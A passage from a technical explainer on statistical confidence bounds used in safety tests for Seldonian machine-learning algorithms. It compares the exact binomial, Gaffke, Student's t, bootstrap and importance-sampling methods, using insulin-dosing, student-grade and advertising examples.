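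The result depends heavily on the size of the bet. With ℓ = 0.05, the same 1,000 days would leave her with about $2.60 and the rule would fail. She may adjust ℓ each day using the scores she has already seen, and much of the research on these methods is about how to do that. *STaR-Bets* (Vorácek and Orabona, 2025) sets the bets so that wealth is on course to reach 1/δ by the last record, since winnings beyond 1/δ don't help the test.

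She could also look at all the records and then pick the single value of ℓ that would have earned the most. The best of many outcomes can average more than $1, but Zhu and Duchi proved that the $1/δ threshold still gives a valid test, confirming a conjecture that Wang and Zhao made in 2003. For 30 in 1,000, the best bet in hindsight gives an upper bound of about 4.5%, which is between the exact binomial and empirical Bernstein figures.

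### Gaffke's bound

Norbert Gaffke proposed another method in 2005. For an upper bound, the user adds one record to the sample, with a score at the top of the range, to account for a bad outcome that the sample happened to miss. The n + 1 records then get random weights, equal to the lengths of the pieces when a stick of length 1 is cut at n random points. Repeating the cuts many times gives a distribution of weighted average scores, and the bound is its 1 − δ quantile. For yes/no data this equals the exact binomial bound, so the example again gives 4.05%. Unlike the exact binomial bound, Gaffke's method also works for graded scores.

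In 2021, Phan and colleagues listed Gaffke's method among the bounds that performed well but lacked a proof. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, July 2026) proved that it holds for every sample size. Gaffke's bound is never higher than the one Phan and colleagues proposed, because theirs takes the largest mean over a set of samples that includes the observed one, while Gaffke's uses only the observed one. Since their bound is never looser than Anderson's or, at practical values of δ, Hoeffding's, neither is Gaffke's.

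Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, show that the bound is never looser than the bound from the best bet in hindsight. Its margin also approaches that of the usual normal approximation as the sample grows, so with plenty of data the guarantee adds almost nothing to the margin. "Inadmissible" means that another valid method is never worse and sometimes better. For three or more records, though, the improvement they found changes the test only for exceptional samples and does not tighten the interval in general.

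Simulations agree with the theory. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared 95% confidence intervals, which bound the mean from both sides, for scores that can only be 0, ½ or 1. He calculated the average width over 3,321 distributions by enumerating every possible sample:

| Method | 5 records | 10 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
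| Anderson | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |

A width of 1 means that the interval covers the whole range and gives no information about the mean. Ming and colleagues likewise found Gaffke's interval the shortest in every setting they tried. Another interval with the same large-sample width was between 1.18 and 4.40 times as wide as Gaffke's, although they note that their coarse approximation of it somewhat overstates the difference.

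Scores take three values when the constraint is that a new dosing rule should not be worse than the old one. If a simulator runs both rules on the same day, that day scores +1 if the new rule does worse, 0 if they do the same and −1 if it does better. Suppose the new rule does worse on 10 of 1,000 days and better on 30. The mean difference is −2 percentage points, and the rule passes if the upper bound on it is at most zero. The scores have a range of 2 rather than 1, which doubles Hoeffding's margin and puts its bound at +5.7 points. Empirical Bernstein gives +1.4 and Gaffke's bound is about −0.9, so the new rule passes only with Gaffke's. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to three outcomes.

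### Which bound to use

For independent yes/no outcomes, the exact binomial bound is the natural choice, and Gaffke's bound is identical to it. For independent graded scores with a known maximum, Gaffke's bound is the tightest of the established methods. Abraham's software computes it in under a millisecond when the scores take a few known values. Hoeffding's bound is useful for quick hand calculations.

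More recently, Zhu and Duchi generalised the exact binomial test to graded scores. Their test, too, matches the power of the normal approximation in large samples, while the test based on the best bet in hindsight does not. They report substantial gains over Anderson-type, betting and empirical Bernstein methods. They also prove that a user may run both their test and the best-bet test and keep the more favourable result without raising δ, a rare exception to the rule against choosing a bound after seeing the data.

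Independence is the condition most likely to fail in practice, and some methods need less of it than others. The proof of Gaffke's bound assumes full independence. For a safety test, Zhu and Duchi's tests need only that a bad policy's expected score on any day, given the scores on all the other days, never falls below the limit. The same condition is enough for SymPol, a method from *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) that averages products of the scores and is never tighter than Gaffke's. Betting day by day needs a still weaker condition, that the expected score stays at or above the limit given only the scores on earlier days.

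Consecutive days from one patient can violate even this last condition. Suppose a dosing rule causes episodes on 2% of days in ordinary weeks and 40% during an illness, with an average above the 5% limit. During a long run of ordinary weeks, the expected score is below the limit, so a gambler who bets on clean days can accumulate a lot of wealth even though the rule is unsafe. Treating each patient's average score as one observation avoids this, but it leaves far fewer records, and the choice of bound matters most in small samples.

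## Student's t bound and the bootstrap

Student's t and the bootstrap are general-purpose tools for bounding a mean. Both usually give smaller margins than the inequalities above, but neither guarantees its error rate for bounded scores. Thomas and colleagues used t in the student-grades and insulin experiments of their 2017 preprint, so much of the practical evidence for Seldonian algorithms comes from experiments that used the t bound.

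### The formula and its assumption

For m independent scores with sample mean X̄ and sample standard deviation σ̂, the upper bound is

X̄ + t(1−δ, m−1) · σ̂ / √m.

σ̂/√m is the standard error, which estimates how far a sample mean typically lands from the population mean. The multiplier t(1−δ, m−1) is the 1 − δ quantile of a bell-shaped curve that William Gosset published in 1908 under the pseudonym "Student". It is larger than the normal distribution's multiplier because σ̂ is an estimate. At δ = 5%, the multiplier is 2.13 for five scores, 1.83 for ten and 1.65 for 1,000, which almost equals the normal multiplier.

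For the dosing rule with 30 harmful outcomes in 1,000 days, σ̂ is 0.171 and the standard error is 0.54 percentage points. The margin is 0.89 points, so the Student's t upper bound is 3.89%, compared with 4.05% for the exact binomial bound and 6.87% for Hoeffding's.

The formula is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. UMass states the condition as a normally distributed sample mean, but this is no weaker, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that the mean of independent scores is exactly normal only if every score is. A bounded score is never normal, so the assumption is always false for such scores, and what matters is how far they depart from normality.

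We expect a small error because, by the central limit theorem, the distribution of the sample mean approaches a normal curve as m grows, whatever the shape of the individual scores' distribution, provided their variance is finite. At a true rate of 3%, the number of harmful outcomes in 1,000 days has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5.4, and its distribution is close to a normal curve. At a true rate of 1% over 100 days, the distribution is far from normal, with a count of 0 in 36.6% of samples, 1 in 37.0% and 2 in 18.5%.

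The central limit theorem gives no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes accurate enough. For yes/no scores with a low rate, the accuracy depends mainly on the expected number of harmful outcomes, not on the number of records. If a harm occurs on one day in 1,000, the mean of 1,000 daily records is about as far from normally distributed as the mean of 100 records of a harm that occurs on one day in 100.

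Because of this approximation, an algorithm that uses t is only quasi-Seldonian, or "semi-safe", as Thomas and colleagues called it in 2015. The 2017 preprint calls for the probability of returning a bad solution to be less than or approximately equal to δ, and for designers to state their false assumptions, since users might not otherwise know about them. The preprint's listing for its regression algorithm opens with such a statement.

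### Skew and the direction of the error

Scores for rare harms have a long right tail, with many zeros and a few large values. In data like these, the sample mean and the sample standard deviation tend to rise and fall together. A sample that happens to contain few bad days has a low mean and also a small spread, while a sample with too many bad days has a high mean and a large spread. (The covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance is the population's third central moment divided by m, which is positive for a right tail and zero for a symmetric distribution.)

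When samples with low means also tend to have narrow margins, the t bound fails more often as an upper bound than as a lower bound. An upper bound errs by falling below the true mean, which happens when the sample mean is low and the margin is too narrow to compensate. A lower bound errs less often because the samples with high means, which could push it above the true mean, have wider margins than usual.

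Suppose a dosing rule's true rate of harmful outcomes is just above the 5% limit. A typical sample of 1,000 days has 50 harmful outcomes and a t margin of 1.13 percentage points. The margin shrinks to 0.96 points with 35 harmful outcomes and grows to 1.28 with 65. As a result, the upper bound is below the true rate in about 6.0% of samples and the lower bound is above it in about 3.9%, compared with a nominal 5% for both.

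A test that caps harm uses the upper bound, so when harms are rare the error makes releasing a bad policy more likely. The 2015 work on policy improvement instead required a lower bound on a policy's performance, and importance weights gave the performance estimates a long right tail, so t was too cautious. Scoring every clean day 1 and every harmful day 0 doesn't help a manufacturer, because the test then needs a lower bound but the tail also moves to the left, and the error rate stays at 6.0%.

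### Samples with no harm in them

An error rate of 6.0% instead of 5% might be tolerable, but the t bound can fail badly when there are fewer harmful outcomes. For example, a dosing rule might have a true rate of 1%, a limit of 0.5% and 100 held-out days. The chance that none of the days contains a harmful outcome is 0.99 to the power 100, or 36.6%. Such a sample has no spread, so the t bound is zero, as in the earlier example, and the rule passes even at δ = 0.0001.

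A single harmful outcome puts the sample mean at 1%, above the limit, so the rule passes only when there are none. This happens in 36.6% of samples, more than seven times the nominal 5%. Even for 100 clean days, the exact binomial bound is 2.95%, so the exact test always returns NSF. This is the right result because 100 days are too few to certify a rate of 0.5%.

Collecting more records shrinks the error slowly. The table gives, for a limit of 0.5% and δ = 5%, the most harmful outcomes with which a rule can pass, and how often a rule just beyond the limit does pass:

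| Records | t: most outcomes | t: bad rule passes | Exact binomial: most outcomes | Exact binomial: bad rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60.6% | none pass | 0% |
| 300 | 0 | 22.2% | none pass | 0% |
| 600 | 1 | 19.8% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12.4% | 1 | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 39 | 6.5% | 38 | 4.7% |

Rejecting any sample that contains no harm fixes the problem at 100 and 300 records. At 600 records, a bad rule would still pass in the 14.9% of samples that contain one harmful outcome. When three harmful outcomes are expected, a sample with only one underestimates both the mean and the spread, and a sample with none is the worst case of the same error.

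The last row also shows that, for yes/no scores, the exact test provides its guarantee while being only slightly stricter than the t test. With 10,000 records, a rule can pass the t test with at most 39 harmful outcomes and the exact test with at most 38.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the assumption of a normal sample mean with simulation. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, draws many new samples from it, and measures how much their means vary. The version that Thomas and colleagues used in 2015 is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), which Bradley Efron published in 1987. They computed a lower bound on performance. For an upper bound on harm, the steps are:

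1. Draw m scores at random from the m recorded ones, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. Take the mean.
2. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the means. A plain bootstrap stops here and, at δ = 5%, takes the 95th percentile as the upper bound.
3. Find the share of the 2,000 means that lie below the original sample mean, and convert it to a position on the normal curve, z₀. If the share is half, z₀ is zero. This is the bias correction.
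4. Leave out each record in turn and recompute the mean of the rest, which gives m slightly different means yᵢ with average ȳ. From these, calculate a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / 6[Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2). This is the acceleration, and it is positive when the sample has a long right tail.
5. Instead of the 95th percentile, use the percentile Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for δ = 5%.

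If z₀ and a are both zero, the last formula gives the 95th percentile. A positive acceleration a raises the percentile, which compensates for the narrow margins of samples that contain few harmful outcomes by chance. For 30 harmful outcomes in 1,000, the plain bootstrap gives an upper bound of about 3.9%. The acceleration is about 0.03, which by itself raises the percentile to roughly the 96th and the bound to about 4.0%, close to the exact bound of 4.05%.

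The bootstrap can correct only for skew that appears in the sample. A resample contains only recorded scores, so a bootstrap upper bound can never exceed the highest of them. In the earlier example of a rare $10 million injury, if all 1,000 days are without cost, every resampled mean is zero. Likewise, if all 100 days are clean, so are all 2,000 resamples. The acceleration formula then divides zero by zero, and a program will either stop with an error or report a bound of zero. If it reports zero, the rule with the 1% rate passes in 36.6% of samples, the same share as with Student's t bound.

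Gaffke's bound also averages scores under random weights, but it avoids this failure by adding a record at the top of the range. Because of that record, it needs a known maximum, unlike the bootstrap.

### The gamma experiment

In 2015 Thomas and colleagues measured how often three bounds err on data with a long right tail. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100, and computed a 95% lower bound on the mean. They repeated this 100,000 times at each of several sample sizes from 20 to 2,000 and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean.

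The first method was their own concentration bound, designed for long-tailed data. It lowers any value above a cutoff to the cutoff, which it chooses using a twentieth of the sample. It made no errors in any trial, so it was far more cautious than the 5% error allowance required. The t bound was too cautious in small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

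The experiment covers only the lower bound, where skew makes the t bound cautious. For an upper bound on the same gamma distribution, the Edgeworth expansion, a standard refinement of the normal approximation, gives the t bound an error rate of roughly 9% with 20 samples, 6% with 200 and a little over 5% with 2,000. The concentration method in its 2015 form wouldn't work for an upper bound on harm, because it caps large values. Capping can only lower the mean, which is harmless in a lower bound but would understate the worst losses in an upper bound.

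The gamma distribution is also a mild test. Its skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, is 1.4, compared with 9.9 for a yes/no harm with a 1% rate. A sample of yes/no harms can be all zeros, which cannot happen with a gamma distribution.

The same paper ran complete policy-improvement algorithms with each of the three bounds on a small grid-navigation problem, a standard control problem called Mountain Car, and an advertising problem built from a large company's data. At δ = 5%, the algorithms never wrongly declared a policy safe in the grid and advertising problems, and did so in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car. As expected, the concentration bound needed the most data and BCa the least, with improvements from as few as 50 recorded runs. These results are encouraging for t and BCa, but they too come from lower bounds on performance. The low error rates may also partly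 reflect good candidates, since an algorithm can err only when its candidate is worse than the baseline.

### The student-grades experiment

The best-known demonstration of a Seldonian algorithm used the t bound on data that suit it much better than data on rare harms. The records cover 43,303 Brazilian students, with each student's nine entrance-exam scores and average grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, over the first three semesters at university. The task is to predict the grade from the scores, under the constraint already described that men's and women's average errors (predicted minus actual grade) differ by at most 0.05 points, with δ = 0.05.

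In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues ran each method once per student, training it on all the others and predicting the grade of the one left out. Three standard methods all overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's:

| Method | Gap in average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty on the gap, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
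| Linear regression with a penalty on the gap, weight 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with penalty, weight 1.0 | 0.00 |

A penalty alone can shrink the gap only if the user chooses the right weight. With a safety test, a poor weight can reduce accuracy or lead to NSF, but the probability of releasing a model that breaks the constraint stays at or below about δ. The method with the safety test had a slightly higher mean squared error than the standard methods.

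All three quasi-Seldonian versions use the t bound and differ only in the penalty, so the table doesn't compare bounds. It also doesn't measure an error rate, because the true gap in the population is unknown and the 43,303 training runs share almost all their data. None of the runs ended in NSF, but that is closer to one success than to 43,303 independent ones.

A rough calculation suggests that Hoeffding's inequality would have been too loose here. The algorithm keeps 80% of the records for the safety test and pairs each man with a woman, which leaves at most about 17,300 pairs. If predictions stay between 0 and 4, each student's error lies between −4 and 4, so the difference within a pair lies between −8 and 8, a range of 16. With δ/2 for each side, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.165, so even a model with no gap would fail a tolerance of 0.05. If the differences within pairs have a standard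 deviation of about one grade point, the t margin is only about 0.015.

The approximation behind the t bound is also good in this case, because prediction errors spread in both directions, no single student can move the average much, and the sample is large. The bound's assumption is false here too, but this probably has only a tiny effect on the error rate.

### Data needs and error rates on synthetic data

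Thomas and colleagues built an artificial hiring problem to compare bounds where the truth is known. Applicants belong to one of two equally large groups, whose aptitudes follow normal distributions with means of 1 and −1. A résumé score equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise. The algorithm must predict aptitude from the résumé score with a straight line, and the average prediction errors of the two groups may differ by at most 0.1.

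The most accurate line multiplies the résumé score by ⅔. The groups' average scores are 2 apart, so their average predictions are only 1.33 apart, while their true average aptitudes differ by 2. The gap is therefore −0.67, however much data the algorithm has. To bring it within 0.1 of zero, the line needs a slope between 0.95 and 1.05, which makes the predictions less accurate overall.

Thomas and colleagues ran 2,000 trials at each sample size with δ = 0.05. The version with Hoeffding's inequality never returned a line that broke the constraint, but it needed about 500,000 applicants before it returned a line in more than half of the trials. The version with Student's t bound needed about 1,500, and the share of trials in which it returned a line that broke the constraint stayed below 5%.

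The t version needed less data than the Hoeffding version by a factor of more than 300, but the test was an easy one for it. The prediction errors of any straight line in this problem are normally distributed within each group, so the differences within pairs are normal too and the t formula is exact on the safety set. The Hoeffding version requires its user to supply a maximum error, and normally distributed errors have no maximum, so strictly speaking its assumption failed in this problem.

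The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues added a harder comparison on the real student records. The task was to predict whether a student's average grade would exceed 3.0 under each of five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials and δ = 0.05. Both a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian version satisfied all five definitions and returned solutions with what the paper calls a reasonable amount of data. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one. Yes/no outcomes aren't normally distributed, so this is better evidence for the t bound than the hiring problem is. But a classifier's errors in large groups of students aren't rare, so the experiment provides little evidence about harms that occur once in 1,000 cases.

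### Using t when the stakes are high

The main argument for t is that caution can also do harm. An algorithm that needs 500,000 records will return NSF for years in many applications, and patients meanwhile stay on the old dosing rule, which may be worse. Thomas and colleagues present quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a compromise between guarantees that require too much data and no guarantee at all. They also mention a standard weaker than t, under which an algorithm may return any solution that the available data don't show to be bad. Under that standard, an exact test for harm at the 5% level would allow release of the dosing rule with a 1% rate, a 0.5% limit and 100 days of records in about 92% of samples.

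Thomas and colleagues also point out that t-tests and bootstrap intervals are common in high-risk medical research. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the two studies they cite are about predicting heart disease, and neither involves deciding to release a treatment because no harm appeared in a sample.

Thomas and colleagues (2015) defend assuming a normal sample mean partly on the grounds that even guaranteed bounds depend on other assumptions. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the rules that generate observations and rewards never change. If a patient's metabolism changes after the data are collected, Hoeffding's bound fails along with the others. They argue that where conditions drift, falsely assuming that the sample mean is normal may be a minor error compared with falsely assuming that conditions are stable.

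This argument is persuasive when t is nearly right, as it is for the student grades. An error rate of 6% instead of 5% hardly matters if next year's students may differ from this year's. The argument is much less persuasive for rare harms, where the error rate can be 20% or 60%. The two errors also add up, because drift doesn't correct a bound that was already too low. A manufacturer can do little in advance about a patient's changing metabolism, but can replace t with the exact binomial bound in one line of code and lose almost no power.

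In 2015, the alternatives to Student's t bound were mostly bounds like Hoeffding's, with margins several times as wide. Gaffke's bound has since been proved, so for independent scores with a known maximum, much of the original reason for accepting an approximate guarantee no longer applies.

The remaining use for Student's t bound is when the loss has no known maximum and no useful guaranteed bound exists. For example, we can always compute a t bound on the mean cost of treating low blood sugar, even if nobody can name the largest possible cost. But the bound relies on the assumption that the possibility of a rare, enormous loss, which makes a guarantee impossible, has no effect on the distribution of the sample mean.

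## Testing a new policy on data from an old one

The bounds so far require scores from the policy under test. A manufacturer who has never run a new dosing rule has only records of days under the old rule. Off-policy evaluation uses records from one policy to estimate how another would perform.

### Why the records cannot simply be replayed

A dose changes the patient's outcome, so data from an old dosing rule doesn't fully show how a new rule would have performed. If the old rule gave the standard dose and the patient had an episode of low blood sugar, the record doesn't show what would have followed a smaller dose. Predictions don't have this problem. A student's grade on file is the same whichever model predicts it, so anyone can compute the error that a new model would have made.

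The manufacturer could keep only the days on which the old rule gave the dose the new rule would have given. But if the old rule gave small doses mostly on exercise days, the episode rate on small-dose days is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary days.

Testing a new policy on old data is harder when the policy makes several decisions in a row. If the new policy gives a smaller insulin dose at breakfast, blood sugar at lunch will be higher than it usually was under the old policy. Most of the old lunch records therefore start from a lower blood sugar level than patients would have under the new policy.

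### Importance sampling

The records become usable if the old policy chose its doses at random with known probabilities. Suppose the old policy (the behaviour policy) gives the standard dose with probability 0.9 and a reduced dose with probability 0.1, and the new policy reverses these probabilities. On average, the records then contain nine times as many standard-dose days as they would under the new policy, and one-ninth as many reduced-dose days.

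Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by multiplying each day's score by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of the recorded dose divided by the old policy's. The weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for the standard dose and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the reduced one. Herman Kahn and Andrew Marshall described the method in 1953 for computer simulations, and Precup, Sutton and Singh applied it to reinforcement learning in 2000.

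Weighted scores have the right average. Write b(a) for the old policy's probability of dose a, e(a) for the new policy's, and H(a) for the mean harm that follows dose a. Under the old policy, the average weighted score is

Σ b(a) × [e(a) / b(a)] × H(a) = Σ e(a) × H(a),

which is the mean harm under the new policy. If episodes follow 5% of standard doses and 1% of reduced ones, the old policy's rate is 4.6%. The weighted average is 0.9 × (1/9) × 5% + 0.1 × 9 × 1% = 1.4%, the same as 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%. The probabilities may also depend on what the policy observes, such as blood sugar or the size of the meal. The identity then holds for each set of observations separately, and so on average.

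The cancellation works only if b(a) is above zero for every dose the new policy might give. This is the support condition, and the effect of violating it depends on whether the bound is upper or lower.

For a whole day of decisions, the score belongs to a trajectory, meaning the sequence of observations, doses and outcomes. Its probability is a product with two kinds of factor. Some describe the policy's choices and the others describe how the patient's body responds. The body responds to a given dose in the same way whichever policy chose it, so those factors cancel in the ratio and leave

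w = Π e(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ), multiplied over the decisions t,

where sₜ is what the policy observes at decision t. Thomas proves this for settings where the policy sees only part of the patient's true state. The manufacturer therefore needs no model of human metabolism, only the two policies' probabilities for the doses on record.

### How much the weighted records are worth

The weights average 1, but their variation makes the estimate less precise. In the two-dose example, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11. If harm is rare and unrelated to the dose, the variance of the weighted scores is about 8.11 times that of ordinary scores, so n weighted days estimate the harm rate about as precisely as n/8.11 days under the new policy.

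That number is the effective sample size, or how many unweighted observations would estimate the mean about as precisely as the weighted ones. For 1,000 recorded days, it is about 123. In practice, people estimate it from the sample's weights, w, with Leslie Kish's formula, (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb because it ignores which dose the harm follows. If harmful episodes follow only the reduced dose, each one carries a weight of 9, and the weighted records estimate the harm rate about as precisely as a ninth as many records from the new policy. If harmful episodes follow only the standard dose, the old policy's records contain nine times as many of them as the new policy's would, and the weighted records are about as precise as nine times as many records from the new policy. Importance sampling was invented for this favourable case, in which a simulation is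 designed to produce the rare event more often.

When a trajectory has several independent decisions, their mean squared weights multiply. For ten choices between the two doses, the product is 8.11 to the power 10, or about 1.2 billion. Nine or ten reduced doses occur in 74% of trajectories under the new policy, but in about one in 110 million under the old policy.

A million recorded trajectories would usually (69% of the time) include none with eight or more reduced doses. The average weight in such a sample is about 0.07 instead of 1, so if harm doesn't depend on the dose, the estimated harm is about 14 times too low. The estimator is unbiased because, on rare occasions, a single trajectory with a weight in the millions or billions offsets these underestimates. But a manufacturer has only one sample, which would most likely make the new policy look far safer than it is.

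For the same million trajectories, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of roughly 13, when the true figure is below one thousandth, because the formula can never give a value below 1. Checking whether the average weight is near 1 is more informative. An average of 0.07 means that the records contain almost none of the situations in which the new policy would operate.

### Capping the weighted scores

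The ordinary bounds fail on weighted scores because the range of those scores is too large. With weights of up to 9 per decision, a score between 0 and 1 can reach 3.5 billion after ten decisions. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives lower bounds on performance that avoid this problem. It scores each trajectory by its return, the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies that score by the trajectory's weight.

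This is the concentration bound from the gamma experiment. Because capping can only lower a mean, a valid lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also valid for the original ones. The procedure is:

1. Multiply each trajectory's return by its importance weight.
2. Set aside a twentieth of the trajectories and use them to choose a cap c, the value predicted to give the highest lower bound on the rest.
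3. In the remaining trajectories, replace every weighted return above c with c.
4. Apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the capped values, with c as the range.

A large cap c inflates the bound's last term, which grows in proportion to the range, while a small cap lowers the mean of the capped values. Like the policy, the cap must be chosen on separate data, because tuning it to the records in the bound would make their capped values depend on each other. Thomas and colleagues call their way of choosing c ad hoc. In his dissertation, Thomas instead used a fifth of the data to choose it, reasoning that this wastes at most 20% of the records.

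They tried the bound on 100,000 trajectories from a simplified version of the Mountain Car problem with 20 decisions per trajectory. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. The best cap was about 100. The 95% lower bounds were:

| Method | Lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
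| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Performance can't be negative, so the last two bounds are useless. Anderson's lower bound avoids this problem because it depends on the largest value in the sample, not the largest possible value. But it requires every record to come from the same old policy. The capped bound doesn't, so a company that has changed its policy several times can pool all its records.

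In their second experiment, Thomas and colleagues simulated visitors to a large company's website, using a simulator fitted to real data. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's clicks per visitor was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 with up to 20 million trajectories.

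Two million trajectories was a practical amount for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a patient with an insulin pump produces only 365 days of records a year. The two advertising policies must also have been fairly similar for the bound to work over 20 decisions, because weights with a mean square of 8.11 per decision would have required more visitors than any website has.

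### The direction of the bound

Capping the weighted scores lowers the estimate of harm, which is unsafe when the goal is an upper bound. Suppose that the new policy gives the reduced dose 90% of the time, that 3% of those days end in an episode, and that the standard dose causes none. The true rate is then 2.7%. The recorded harmful days all have weighted scores of 9, and capping them at 1 lowers the average to 0.3%.

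Missing support has the same effect. Suppose the old policy always gave the standard dose, after which 1% of days end in an episode. The new policy gives the standard dose on 80% of days and a double dose on the other 20%, and half of the double-dose days end in an episode. The new policy's true rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%. Every recorded day has weight 0.8, so the weighted average is only 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%, which leaves out all the harm from double doses because none were recorded. Thomas and colleagues prove that, for scores that can't be negative, missing support can only lower the average of the weighted scores. A lower bound on performance therefore stays valid, but an upper bound on harm does not.

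The remedy is to turn harm into its opposite before weighting. Let h be a harm score between 0 and 1. Then 1 − h is also between 0 and 1 and measures how well a day went. Let L be a lower bound, at confidence 1 − δ, on the average of w(1 − h) under the old policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ E_old[w(1 − h)] ≤ E_new[1 − h] = 1 − E_new[h],

and so E_new[h] ≤ 1 − L.

Capping and missing support both lower L, which raises the bound on harm. In the double-dose example, the average of w(1 − h) is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, so even with plenty of data the bound on harm can't go below about 20.8%. This is 0.8% from standard doses plus the 20% of days with a double dose, because the calculation treats every dose that the old policy never tried as certain harm. For the ten-decision policy, with an average weight of 0.07 in the sample, the bound would exceed 90% and the algorithm would return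 No Solution Found (NSF).

Thomas gives this construction in his dissertation and warns against reversing the steps. Weighting the harm first and then subtracting it from its maximum gives the scores a long lower tail, where capping doesn't help.

### What caution costs, and a tighter bound from 2026

The flip increases the variance because every harmless day now contributes its weight instead of zero. Suppose the earlier 1,000 days with 30 harmful outcomes came from the old two-dose policy, with 27 harmful outcomes on 900 standard-dose days and 3 on 100 reduced-dose days. The weighted estimate of harm is still (27/9 + 3 × 9)/1,000 = 3%. The weighted harm scores have a variance of about 0.24, while the flipped scores have a variance of about 6.9, which comes almost entirely from the weights.

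For a single decision with a known largest weight of 9, and if the support condition holds, the manufacturer can instead bound the weighted harm directly, as a score between 0 and 9. The table compares the two approaches at δ = 5%, with figures from 1,000 days under the new policy itself in the last row:

| Data and method | Empirical Bernstein | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, flipped scores | 33.4% | 16.4% |
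| Old policy, direct bound with known maximum | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| New policy, no weights | 5.3% | 4.05% |

Against a 5% limit, only Gaffke's bound on the new policy's own records passes.

Gaffke's bound is the main recent improvement for this problem. For a lower bound, its extra record is placed at the bottom of the range instead of the top, so the user needs to know only the smallest possible score. Vlassis and Thomas's July 2026 proof covers nonnegative scores, including weighted returns. A user therefore needs neither the cap nor records set aside to choose it. On the flipped scores, this lowers the upper bound on harm from 33.4% to 16.4%. Testing a single new policy that differs this much from the old one still takes far more than 1,000 days of data, because the records contain too little information about the new policy, whichever bound is used.

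The choice between the flipped and direct versions depends on the largest weight. The direct bound is tighter in the example because that weight is only 9. Over ten decisions the largest weight would be 3.5 billion, and the direct bound would always exceed 100%. The flipped version also remains valid if the support condition fails.

### Estimators with less variance

Other estimators reduce the variance of the weighted scores, and each gives something up.

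Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. A dose at dinner can't change the outcome after breakfast, so including the dinner ratio in the breakfast score adds noise without correcting anything. In the ten-decision example, the mean squared weight for an outcome after the fifth decision is about 35,000, compared with 1.2 billion for the full product. The estimate remains unbiased. The method doesn't help if the harm appears only at the end of the day, because the last outcome is still weighted by the product of all the ratios. With negative rewards, the estimate can also fall far below zero, and the capped bound needs scores that don't. Thomas proposed a normalised version that never goes below zero and used it for most of his experiments.

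Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides the sum of weighted scores by the sum of the weights instead of by n. An average weight of 0.07 therefore no longer lowers the estimate, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. The estimate is biased, though. With one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's score, which is an unbiased estimate of the old policy's value. As records accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's value.

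In a grid-navigation problem, Thomas found that combining the per-decision form of this estimator with the bootstrap gave by far the tightest bounds. But when the new policy was worse than the old one and there were few trajectories, the error rate rose well above the 5% target. He argued that this is tolerable for policy improvement because the bounds were still reasonable for the old policy, so they would seldom lead anyone to conclude that the new policy was better.

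The argument doesn't apply to a fixed cap on harm. If the limit is episodes on 5% of days, and the old policy causes them on 2% of days and the new one on 8%, a test that uses an estimate starting near the old policy's rate will tend to pass the new policy.

A model-based estimate needs no weights. The manufacturer fits a simulator of the patient to the records and runs the new policy in it. Its variance is low, but any error in the simulator carries over to the estimate and may not shrink with more data. If the simulator responds incorrectly to small doses, a million simulated days give a precise but wrong estimate of the rate. A confidence interval from those days accounts only for the randomness of the simulation, so it offers no guarantee about the patient.

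The doubly robust estimator combines the two ideas. For one decision, it is

M(new) + w × (h − M(a)),

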